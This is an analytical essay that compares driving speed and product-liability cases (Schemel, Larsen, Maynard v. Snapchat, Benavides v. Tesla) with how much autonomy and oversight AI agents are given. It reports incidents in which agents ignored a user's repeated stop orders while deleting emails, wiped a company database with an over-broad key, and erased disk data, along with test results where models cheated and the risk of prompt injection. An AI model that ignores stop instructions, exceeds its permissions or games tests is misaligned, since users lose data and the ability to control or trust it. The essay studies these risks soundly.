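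These results concern the average speed of traffic, whereas the ordinary-use argument is about what one person chooses to do. Three Australian studies compared the speeds of cars that had crashed with those of other cars at the same places. In one, 29 of the 234 cars recorded at about 60 km/h had crashed, compared with 9 of the 11 at about 80. The sample was chosen to include crashes, so these shares are not a driver's chance of crashing. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed all three studies and found that risk rises with an individual's speed in the same way as with the average speed, though perhaps slightly less steeply. They accept the statistician Ezra Hauer's criticism that the studies did not control for the kind of driver. People who speed may also be more reckless in other ways, so speed alone may explain less of the difference.

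### The same speed has become safer

The danger of driving at a given speed also depends on the car, the road and the driver, and all three have changed. The US road death rate fell by four fifths in six decades, from about 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 3.35 in 1975 and 1.10 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, and is the second lowest since current federal records began in 1975.

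The rate has not fallen steadily. It was already down to 1.08 in 2014, according to NHTSA's yearly figures, so the country made no net progress over the next eleven years. Deaths rose during the pandemic and have since fallen. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that 7,770 people died in the first quarter of 2026, or 0.99 per 100 million miles, and reports this as the 16th quarterly decline in a row. The first quarter usually has a lower rate than the rest of the year. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit whose estimates run higher than the government's, puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12.

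Better vehicles explain much of the long fall. Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) that these technologies saved about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. But belts only work when people wear them, and the share of Americans who do rose from about one in seven in the early 1980s to about nine in ten today, so it is hard to divide the credit between engineering and behaviour. Recent changes are even harder to explain. According to Claims Journal's *Traffic Fatalities Down in First Half of 2025* (2025), the National Safety Council attributed a 13 percent drop in deaths in that period to safer roads, speeds, vehicles and people and to better care after crashes. This explanation includes almost every factor that could have helped, without separating their effects.

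This history supports the ordinary-use argument in one respect, because it shows that people can make a dangerous technology much safer without giving it up. But driving fast is still far more dangerous than driving slowly. Elvik and colleagues found no sign that speed matters less in newer cars, and suggest that it may matter more. For example, an old car might have crashed at either 50 or 55 km/h, whereas a car with emergency braking may stop in time at 50 but not at 55.

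### Do drivers spend the safety they gain?

If a car feels safer, its driver may go faster or pay less attention. Economists and psychologists call this risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that it had cancelled out the benefit of the safety rules the United States introduced in the 1960s. On his analysis, the rules saved some people inside cars, but pedestrian deaths and total crashes rose.

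In the best-known experiment, run in Munich in the 1980s, some of a company's taxis had anti-lock brakes and others did not. The psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl found that the two groups had about the same number of accidents. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, reported that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less well.

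Seat belts do not seem to have had this effect. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states as they introduced seat belt laws. Deaths inside cars fell. If belted drivers had become careless, one would expect more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but these did not rise significantly. A possible reason for the difference is that drivers can feel better brakes working on every trip, while a belt does nothing noticeable until a crash.

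If drivers always fully offset safety improvements by taking more risks, the death rate could not have fallen by four fifths. Peltzman's strong claim therefore looks wrong, but drivers can still cancel out the benefit of a particular improvement, as the Munich taxi drivers did.

Automation that works well may be especially prone to this, because it frees the user to stop paying attention. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the death of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes before the car drove under a lorry, and he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings. This is only one case, but someone who has watched an AI agent succeed a hundred times has a similar reason to stop checking its work.

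### An agent's stopping distance

Katja Grace and colleagues apply stopping distance to AI in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), where "x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction. They start from the fact that perfect brakes are not enough if the driver has no time to react. People likewise need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose what to do. They argue that if AI makes events move fast enough, people will have little control over them, and that a future people are not steering is likely to be bad for them.

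Grace and colleagues also point out that AI may speed up the detection of dangers as well as the dangers themselves, and that it is unclear whether AI will accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. These objections matter less if we apply the argument to one agent and one user, where we can count.

Suppose an agent takes an action every 5 seconds and its user reviews its work every 10 minutes. The agent takes 120 actions before anyone can step in. If it makes a mistake at a random point between reviews, it will take about 60 more actions, on average, before the next one. If one action in a thousand is a mistake, about one in nine of these 10-minute periods will contain at least one mistake.

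The number of actions an agent takes between reviews is the equivalent of a car's reaction distance, vt. It equals the rate at which the agent acts multiplied by the time between reviews, so doubling either one doubles the number of unreviewed actions. The calculation involves no square or fourth power. The danger grows faster than the number of unreviewed actions only if some other factor is involved, such as the agent building on its own mistakes.

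*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model of this kind. Reviewing an action costs money, and leaving it unreviewed risks harm. The expected harm from each unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that go unreviewed, because errors spread from one action to the next. When the basic harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is to leave 78 percent of actions unreviewed. When the basic harm is 80 percent of the cost of a review, that share falls to 8 percent. When it exceeds the cost of a review, a person should review every action. The model shows why one level of autonomy can't suit every job, but the link between harm and the share of unreviewed actions is an assumption, "not... an estimated relationship".

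A car's braking distance depends on its speed. An agent can also keep going after someone tries to stop it, but how far it goes depends on whether someone has built a way to stop it. Wang and colleagues describe how a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software begin to delete her email. She repeatedly told it to stop, early enough that some of the emails could have been saved, but it carried on, and she could not halt it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

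Delay can be expensive even when the software is much simpler than an AI agent. In 2012 a faulty update to the trading software of the firm Knight Capital lost it $440 million in 45 minutes. If the losses mounted evenly, that was nearly $10 million a minute, and a person who stopped the software after 5 minutes would have kept the loss to about $50 million. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the case to illustrate a general formula:

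expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × size of the harm

In their formula, more automation raises the second factor because fewer people can catch a failure before it does damage. They leave measuring the size of the increase to future research.

### What could stand for speed?

A car's speed is a single number, and a driver can read it off a dial. Autonomy has no such number. The Knight Institute's essay puts the user's roles in order, from operator to observer, but does not say how much more autonomy one role gives an agent than another. At least three quantities could play the part of speed:

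- *Steps between checks*: how many actions the agent takes before a person looks at its work.
- *Breadth of permissions*: how many files, accounts and tools it can use, and what it may do with them.
- *Irreversible actions*: how much of what it does nobody can undo.

The number of steps an agent takes is the easiest aspect of its autonomy to count, and it is also the one for which research comes closest to a measured risk curve. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran an agent 357 times on 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment. They used the runs to estimate how likely an agent was to break a safety rule within the next five steps, for example by emailing customers' personal details. In tasks that involved communicating with other people, an agent that had reached even a mild-risk state had an 85 percent chance of a violation. In system administration and debugging,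 the chance was below 5 percent from any state.

The danger of the same five steps therefore varied enormously with the task. The exact figures are less certain, because the researchers classified most steps by which tool the agent used and how sensitive the files were, so they could not tell whether the agent had removed the personal details before it sent the email. They also tested only one kind of model.

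*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents' safety over many turns, includes 16 runs that ended in unsafe behaviour. None of them went wrong in the first four turns, and half had gone wrong by turn 11. A four-turn trial would have missed all of these failures, but the 16 runs can't show how common such failures are, because all of them were unsafe.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a person. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task's length increased by a fixed amount. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data can't establish how the rate changes within a task. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length,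 and mixing easy and hard tasks can make the rate seem to fall even if it is constant or rising within each one. These curves also measure failure to finish a task rather than harm, and an agent can give up without doing damage or break something while succeeding.

A single step can also cause serious harm. At PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, a coding agent deleted the main database and its backups in about nine seconds. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, it used a single command, and the company's service was down for 30 hours. Even a review every ten seconds would have been useless. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) suggests counting the occasions on which an agent could break a safety rule, which is a better measure than counting steps. If the chance of a violation on each occasion is at least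 ε, the chance of at least one violation in n occasions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent may have no such occasions while reading a thousand public web pages, but several in a minute while tidying a database.

Permissions and irreversibility determine what can happen on each occasion. The PocketOS agent used an access key issued for managing web domains, but the key also allowed it to delete the company's data. Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache and erased a whole section of the user's disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Unlike speed, neither permissions nor irreversibility changes smoothly. Going from 50 to 51 km/h adds a little danger, whereas giving an agent one more permission can turn a harmless mistake into the loss of a company's records.

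### Incident counts without mileage

Records of real incidents offer some evidence of how harm varies with autonomy. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events, including 336 in which a generative AI system had itself taken an action. Among those 336, the share that involved actual harm, rather than a demonstration that harm was possible, was 8 percent for assistants, 8 percent for systems that needed approval, 24 percent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones.

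Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as the effect of autonomy. Most events in the catalogue are weaknesses that researchers found and reported before anyone was hurt. Only two of the events involving systems that needed approval were attacks or failures in actual use, compared with 33 of those involving fully autonomous systems. The percentages may therefore reflect how people discovered the problems more than how dangerous the systems were.

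Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 695 incidents. In 60 of them, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 involved highly autonomous systems. They draw no conclusion from the difference because they counted only reported incidents. The difference is also unsurprising, since they classed a system as highly autonomous when it worked without a person involved at each step.

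Both collections lack an equivalent of miles driven. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident at each level of autonomy, so the counts can't be turned into rates. Researchers have not established anything like the Power Model for steps between checks, for permissions or for irreversible actions. To do so for the time between checks, they could copy the road studies by finding a company that moves from reviewing its agents every ten minutes to every twenty, and comparing the harm per thousand tasks before and after, with the agents, tasks and permissions unchanged. There are good reasons to expect more harm when people check less, but until someone does such a study, there is no basis for saying how much more.

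## If speed is what the maker sells, is speeding misuse?

In the 1960s, a man hurt by a speeding car sued the company that had built it. American judges had to decide whether driving a car at a speed its maker had designed it to reach, and had advertised, is use or misuse. If it is misuse, the maker can fairly ask people to judge the car by normal driving; otherwise, they should also consider what happens at top speed.

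### The Impala at 115 miles per hour

Michael Bigham drove a 1960 Chevrolet Impala at about 115 miles per hour into the back of a car doing 55 on an Indiana highway. The crash paralysed Philip Schemel, a passenger in the slower car, from the neck down for a month. When the court ruled, TIME reported that his left arm and leg were still partly paralysed. Bigham's insurer paid Schemel, who then sued General Motors.

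According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (Seventh Circuit, 1967), Schemel argued that a car able to go as fast as the Impala served no useful purpose. He also argued that General Motors should have foreseen that somebody would drive it that fast, and that its advertisements encouraged irresponsible people to try. He did not claim that anything in the car was broken, but he thought the company should have fitted a governor, a device that caps a car's speed.

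The case never reached a jury. General Motors asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana to dismiss it, so the judge had to assume that Schemel's allegations were true and decide whether they amounted to a legal claim. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), he ruled that they did not. A carmaker need not make speeding impossible, he wrote, any more than a maker of guns or knives must make their wrongful use impossible. Senators had discussed limiting top speeds that spring, and Congress had then passed a car safety act without such a limit. If there was to be a limit, the judge wanted one national standard, not rules "hammered out, higgledy-piggledy" in one lawsuit after another.

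The appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that a maker is liable for harm when its product is used lawfully and for the purpose it was supplied for, and Bigham's speed was illegal. It said that a maker must also avoid hidden dangers, but that everyone knows driving too fast is dangerous. Like the trial judge, the majority thought that legislators should set safety standards for cars.

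General Motors called the extra speed of its 115-mph family car "reserve power", and said it let drivers overtake and reduced strain on the engine during long drives. The majority held that the company had no duty to hide this power in its advertising. Judge Cummings, who voted with the majority, called the advertisements "reprehensible", but pointed out that Schemel had not claimed that Bigham read them.

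Judge Roger Kiley's dissent is close to the core-promise argument. He wrote that General Motors could not promote a speed and then call its use unintended. The talk of reserve power showed that the company had planned for that speed, and the advertising showed that it wanted customers to know. He added that General Motors could be liable if a faulty part caused crashes only at high speed, so it already had to expect people to drive that fast. In 44 of the 50 states, the highest legal speed limit was 70 mph or less.

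Kiley also objected to the majority's use of the obviousness of the danger. If a driver takes an obvious risk and gets hurt, it may be fair to say he accepted the risk. But Schemel was a passenger in a car travelling at a lawful speed, and Kiley doubted that even the most careful driving could have saved him. Kiley wanted a jury to hear the evidence, though he did not conclude that General Motors was liable. He thought that jurors, most of whom would be drivers, might well decide that reserve power was worth an occasional injury to an innocent person.

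### From intended use to foreseeable events

The majority relied on *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), which the same court had decided the year before. A driver had died in a side collision in a station wagon whose X-shaped frame had no side rails to protect the driver. The court held that the "intended purpose" of a car does not include collisions, even if the maker can foresee them. This rule goes further than the ordinary-use argument needs, because it lets a judge leave crashes out altogether. Someone who judged a car by its record in ordinary driving would find that most trips end without a crash, but would still count the crashes that happened.

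Two years later, another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, refused to follow *Evans* in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). A head-on crash had driven the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. General Motors again argued that nobody intends a car to crash. The court replied that people buy cars to travel on roads, which always carries some risk of a collision. It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are at some time involved in an accident that injures or kills someone. Since collisions were "statistically inevitable", the maker had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they caused, though it did not have to build a crash-proof car.

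The public argument had moved in the same direction. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked carmakers for blaming crashes on reckless drivers. He opened with the Corvair, the model in which Larsen was hurt. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, credit Nader with presenting car safety as a responsibility shared by drivers, road builders and manufacturers. They think that AI developers similarly concentrate on one component, the model and its test scores, and neglect the organisations that use it. Nader's title also raises the possibility that a badly designed car can be dangerous in ordinary driving too.

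Most courts came to prefer *Larsen*, and the Seventh Circuit overruled *Evans* in 1977. That removed much of the support for *Schemel*. In a footnote to *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.*, a 2022 ruling about another speeding driver, the Supreme Court of Georgia wrote that it could not tell how much of *Schemel* the Seventh Circuit still considered good law.

The result in *Schemel* has held up better than its reasoning. A court can accept *Larsen* and still reject a claim like Schemel's, because even careful drivers have collisions, but driving at 115 miles per hour is a choice. A Michigan appeals court did so in *Halbrook v. Honda Motor*, a 1997 case about a motorcycle. It agreed that makers can foresee speeding, especially when they advertise a vehicle's speed and acceleration, but held that they have no duty to reduce either. The danger depended partly on the rider, and the court thought people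 might have been hurt even if no vehicle could exceed the highway limit.

### A filter that showed the driver's speed

In September 2015, a driver in Georgia hit Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles per hour and severely injured him. She was using a Snapchat filter that printed her speed on a photo or video. Maynard and his wife claimed that she had told her passengers she wanted to reach 100 miles per hour so she could share the result in the app. They sued her, and also sued Snap, the app's maker, for designing the filter negligently.

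The lower courts threw out the claim against Snap. The Georgia Court of Appeals held that a designer owes no duty to people hurt by someone else's intentional misuse of a product. The Supreme Court of Georgia reversed in 2022, holding that a maker choosing between designs must take reasonable care to reduce the risks it can reasonably foresee. Intentional misuse may make a risk harder to foresee, or may turn out to be the real cause of the injury, but it does not automatically end the designer's duty. The judges relied on an earlier case in which a woman fell against an exercise machine that nobody was using. The court in that case had said that judges need not sort events into use, misuse and abnormal use, because the duty depends on whether the maker could foresee the danger.

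On this approach, calling Bigham's driving "misuse" would not by itself have ended Schemel's case. A judge would still have had to ask how likely somebody was to drive that way, and what General Motors could reasonably have done about it.

To show that Snap could foresee the danger, the Maynards alleged that it knew users were treating 100 miles per hour as a game, had designed its products to encourage them, and knew of at least one earlier crash. Snap had warned users not to "Snap and drive", but the warning did not protect it at that stage, and the court counted it among the facts suggesting that Snap had foreseen the danger. Because the app kept installing updates, Snap might have been able to change the filter after learning how people used it, whereas General Motors had no such way to alter an Impala it had already sold.

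Two justices dissented. Like the majority in *Schemel*, they thought a designer has to plan only for lawful uses of a lawful product. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, objects instead that the case had already lasted six years without a decision on whether it could go forward, and that a company that wins in the end still has to pay for years of litigation. He also notes that passengers can use the filter harmlessly on a plane or train.

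The ruling meant only that the Maynards had alleged enough about Snap's duty for the case to continue. In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc* (2023), the Court of Appeals of Georgia held that they had also alleged enough about the filter having caused the crash. Neither court found that the filter was badly designed or that Snap had to pay anything.

In cases like this, it matters a great deal whether the company encouraged reckless driving. The Georgia court contrasted Snap with Apple, which a family had sued in California after a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into their car. Apple won, and the Georgia judges noted that nobody had accused it of encouraging reckless driving.

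### Two tests of a bad design

Once a court accepts that a maker has a duty to design with care, it needs a way to recognise a design that falls short. American courts mostly use two tests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), a court filing in support of the carmaker Tesla, sets out the versions that Florida courts use:

- Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when somebody uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
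- Under the *risk-utility test*, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

A fast car does well on the consumer-expectations test. An ordinary buyer knows that a car at 115 is hard to stop and that a crash will probably kill someone, so the Impala was no more dangerous than people expected. It would fail the test if its tyres burst at 100, because a buyer expects a car to hold together at the speeds it can reach. The test therefore favours makers whose products are dangerous in well-known ways. That is odd in Schemel's case, because he had not bought the Impala and could not have refused the risk.

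The risk-utility test is harder for General Motors to pass. The obvious alternative design is the same Impala with a governor set at, say, 85 miles per hour. In principle, its engine would have just as much power for overtaking at 60 and would be under no more strain on a long drive at 70. "Reserve power" is a good reason for a strong engine, but not for giving a family car the last 30 miles per hour of its top speed.

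But a governor would also have prevented less harm than one might think. Kiley cited figures from the National Safety Council showing that a third of fatal accidents involved excess speed, which includes driving too fast for the conditions, but only a tenth involved a car doing more than 70. A cap at 85 could at best have prevented some of that tenth, and would not have stopped anyone from driving at 50 through a village. Police cars and ambulances would have needed an exemption. A cheap device that saves even a few percent of the people who die on the roads may still be worth having, and some legislators now require speed-limiting technology. But a jury could reasonably have decided for either side.

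The two tests roughly match the two ways of arguing about speed. People who point out that everybody knows cars are dangerous are appealing to consumers' expectations, while those who ask why the car has to go that fast are asking for a comparison of designs.

### Autopilot on the wrong road

In April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

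The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes several ways McGee had misused Autopilot, some of which Tesla could see. The owner's manual warned drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where the crash happened. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which turned Autopilot off because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla's system recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

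Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two design defects that the judge let the jury consider. Drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, and it did too little to make sure they were watching the road. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by a law firm that defends companies, notes that the judge thought a reasonable jury could find the design defective under either test.

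In August 2025, the jury found the driver mostly responsible and Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It was the first verdict by a federal jury over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", much as the majority in *Schemel* had written that "the manufacturer is not an insurer", but in February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

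Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued in a brief that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. In their view, ordinary buyers did not expect a car to restrict where they could use Autopilot, watch them through a camera or brake for objects outside its lane. They added that such braking can cause crashes when a car stops for a hazard that isn't there, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from offering new safety features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also took Tesla's side. They asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the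 appeal as pending in August.

The business groups are right that nobody should judge a 2019 car by later standards. But one of the missing features was close to something Tesla had already built. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on roads other than highways, so the software could already distinguish between kinds of road. McGee went faster only because he was pressing the accelerator, which also helps Tesla's case. The victims' own experts accepted that he could still have accelerated with Autopilot switched off, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway.

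The advertising evidence has the same gap as in *Schemel*. A Tesla commercial told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but there was no evidence that McGee saw it. He said he had probably watched videos, online or on Tesla's website, and that one showed people driving without their hands on the wheel. He also said he knew the car could not drive itself and that it was his job to stop at signs.

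The verdict did not make carmakers responsible for all reckless driving, and older defences still succeed. *Estate of Syron v. Ford Motor Co* (2025), a State Bar of Michigan summary, describes another case about fatal misuse. The judges found for Ford because the driver's failure to put the vehicle in park caused the deaths.

### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from an AI system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. The maker of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, has to assess the risks of this misuse as well as those of intended use. The people who oversee the system must also be able to stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much. The maker therefore has to plan for users who stop checking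 the system's output.

The Act also settles Kiley's quarrel with General Motors for the systems it covers. It defines a system's intended purpose by the maker's sales materials and public statements as well as the instructions, so a company that advertises unsupervised work could not easily rely on a manual that calls such work misuse. But the duties to assess misuse apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent that sorts email will usually not be one.

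The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers far more products, expressly including software, and applies to those that go on sale from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine operator loses concentration.

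The directive also treats the reckless third party differently than the Florida jury did. If a defect and another person's conduct together cause an injury, the maker still owes the victim full compensation, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the other person. Under the directive, Schemel would still have to prove that a high top speed is a defect, but if he did, Bigham's recklessness would not reduce what General Motors owed him.

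The directive's main limit for AI agents is the kind of harm it covers. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for data or property used only for work. A family whose photographs are deleted by an agent may therefore have a claim, but PocketOS, the company that lost its main database to a coding agent, would not. American courts also usually leave purely financial losses between businesses to their contracts. The law on defective products developed to deal with injuries to people, whereas much of the damage agents have done so far has been to files, money and privacy.

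Lawsuits over AI have begun to test some of these ideas. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot app could count as a product for claims about its design. The mother of a teenager who killed himself after using the app had brought the suit. The ruling matters for agents because a company can avoid the tests for bad design altogether if its software is not a product. An early suit about an agent, which Amazon filed against the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, concerned permission to enter a site rather than harm to the agent's user. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' Amazon accounts while disguised as an ordinary web browser.

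### Is an agent's danger obvious to its buyer?

The majority in *Schemel* thought that General Motors had nothing to warn anyone about, because everyone knows that driving fast is dangerous. The makers of AI agents could offer a similar defence. Most buyers have heard that AI makes mistakes, and some makers are blunt about the risks of removing supervision. Anthropic's coding tool, for instance, has a setting that turns off requests for approval. The setting's name includes the words "dangerously skip permissions", so someone who chooses it can hardly claim to have had no warning.

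Knowing that an agent can make mistakes helps its user much less than knowing that speed is dangerous helps a driver. A driver can check the speedometer, hear the engine and feel the car drift in a bend. Drivers also learn from lessons and speed limits roughly how fast is too fast. The user of an agent has hardly any of this. In Gray Swan's tests, some models cheated far more often than others, and a buyer could not have guessed which ones from watching a few tasks go well. At PocketOS, the danger came from an access key that could do more than its stated purpose suggested.

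Users therefore know that agents can be dangerous, but often can't foresee the specific dangers. This weakens the *Schemel* defence, because the majority's rule required makers to avoid hidden dangers. Suppose an agent deletes a file after its user has told it to ask first. The user knew that agents make mistakes, but would not have expected this one to ignore the instruction, so the agent might well fail the consumer-expectations test. If the user had switched off all approval requests and given the agent access to all the company's records, the maker could more plausibly say that the danger was obvious.

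The maker may also know more than any buyer. Snap could learn how people used its filter, and Tesla had a record of McGee's strikeouts. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can often see how many users turn off approvals and what goes wrong afterwards. The more it learns, the harder it is to say it could not have foreseen unsupervised use. It can also change the software in response.

Even when a danger is obvious to the buyer, that also does not protect other people. If a lawyer's agent sends a confidential reply to the wrong client, the person whose secrets it reveals may not know that the lawyer uses an agent. Kiley made the same point about Schemel, who had no say in how fast Bigham drove.

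## Can an agent be made safe without losing what makes it useful?

The obvious safer alternative to the Impala was the same car with a cap on its speed. Some critics think AI agents have no such alternative, because anything that makes an agent safe also stops it from doing the work people want it for. If they are right, the core-promise argument is very strong, because a record of restrained agents would cover a different and much less useful product.

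### The case of OpenClaw

In *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, Dania Durnas writes that OpenClaw, a popular agent, is "only useful when it's dangerous." OpenClaw is free software that the programmer Peter Steinberger first built in a weekend. It runs all day on its user's computer, with full access to their files, email, calendar and the internet. People have used it to clear thousands of emails in days and to run whole businesses by text message.

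Durnas lists nine ways to secure OpenClaw, then argues that they defeat its purpose. Without internet access, autonomy or permission to change files, it is basically ChatGPT with extra work for its owner. Durnas compares this to childproofing a kitchen by taking out the knives, the stove and the oven, which makes the kitchen safe but leaves little that anyone can cook in it.

Durnas writes for Aikido, which sells security software and benefits when readers worry about security, although the advice here is simply not to use OpenClaw. The list of nine steps is more informative than the slogan and only partly supports it. Some steps do remove abilities, such as disabling the browser or keeping the agent on a separate machine with no sensitive data. Others barely limit what the user can do, such as requiring a password-like token for every connection, replacing access keys every 90 days, keeping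 logs, and refusing connections from other computers. Early versions accepted connections from anywhere by default, which exposed tens of thousands of copies to the internet. Closing that gap made the agent safer and hardly any less useful. Steinberger had told a security researcher that he didn't want to prioritise security, so part of the danger came from neglect rather than from what OpenClaw was for.

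Durnas considers the danger of prompt injection unfixable. An agent reads emails, documents and web pages that strangers have written, and the model may treat something in them as an instruction from its user. OpenClaw's own documentation says the problem is "not solved". Durnas argues that fixed rules can't remove it, because an agent has to interpret ordinary language to be useful.

*OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, by Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2026), quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on a "fundamental tension" in these systems: the more access people give them, the more interesting and the more dangerous they become. Unlike Durnas, he doesn't say that a safe version would be useless. He was glad that hobbyists were trying OpenClaw before large companies did, because their experience would show how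 such systems fail, but he suggested that the average user stay away.

### Mitchell and colleagues on full autonomy

A group at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and publishes software for building agents, has made the most systematic case against unsupervised agents. Its *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) says that the risks to people's safety "arise from the same benefits that motivate AI agent development". One benefit is that a developer no longer has to predict everything the system will do. That saves a great deal of work, but it also means that nobody has considered in advance whether each action is safe.

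In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and drew up a list of 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. For each value, they considered what happens as people give agents more control. They concluded that risks to privacy, security and safety rise, while an agent may also become more helpful and efficient. For example, an agent connected to a bank account can buy things for its owner, but it can also empty the account.

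"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues analyse what people have written about agents and don't measure benefit or harm. Their finding of "no clear benefit" also fits poorly with their own view that agents become more helpful at every level of autonomy. Their definition of full autonomy, which covers systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", leaves a large grey area. A coding agent in a sealed-off workspace writes and runs new code, but whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on whether the workspace's limits are the kind of constraint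 the definition means.

Mitchell and colleagues share Durnas's worry but disagree about the remedy. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, because they think giving up some autonomy reduces an agent's risk more than its usefulness. Durnas denies this, at least for OpenClaw.

### Tools that turn into agents

People were arguing about whether usefulness requires autonomy long before OpenClaw. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AI could stay a tool. A tool in his sense works out which action would best serve some aim and shows it to a person, while an agent works out the action and carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought that a very advanced AI of this kind could be extremely useful and much safer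 than an agent.

The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". For example, Google Maps gives people good directions, but what they want is to be at their destination without having to drive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

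Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a whole process gets when one part of it speeds up. Suppose an agent drafts an email in 10 seconds and a person takes 20 seconds to check it. Even an infinitely fast agent would cut the total only from 30 seconds to 20, while removing the person would cut it to 10. As agents get faster, the person's check takes up a larger share of the total time, and the temptation to remove it grows.

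Human review may eventually stop improving an agent's work. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a computer. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. If the same happens with email, a person's approval will take time without preventing harm. But chess has an agreed goal and a clear result, whereas with email only the user may know that an otherwise good reply would offend a particular client.

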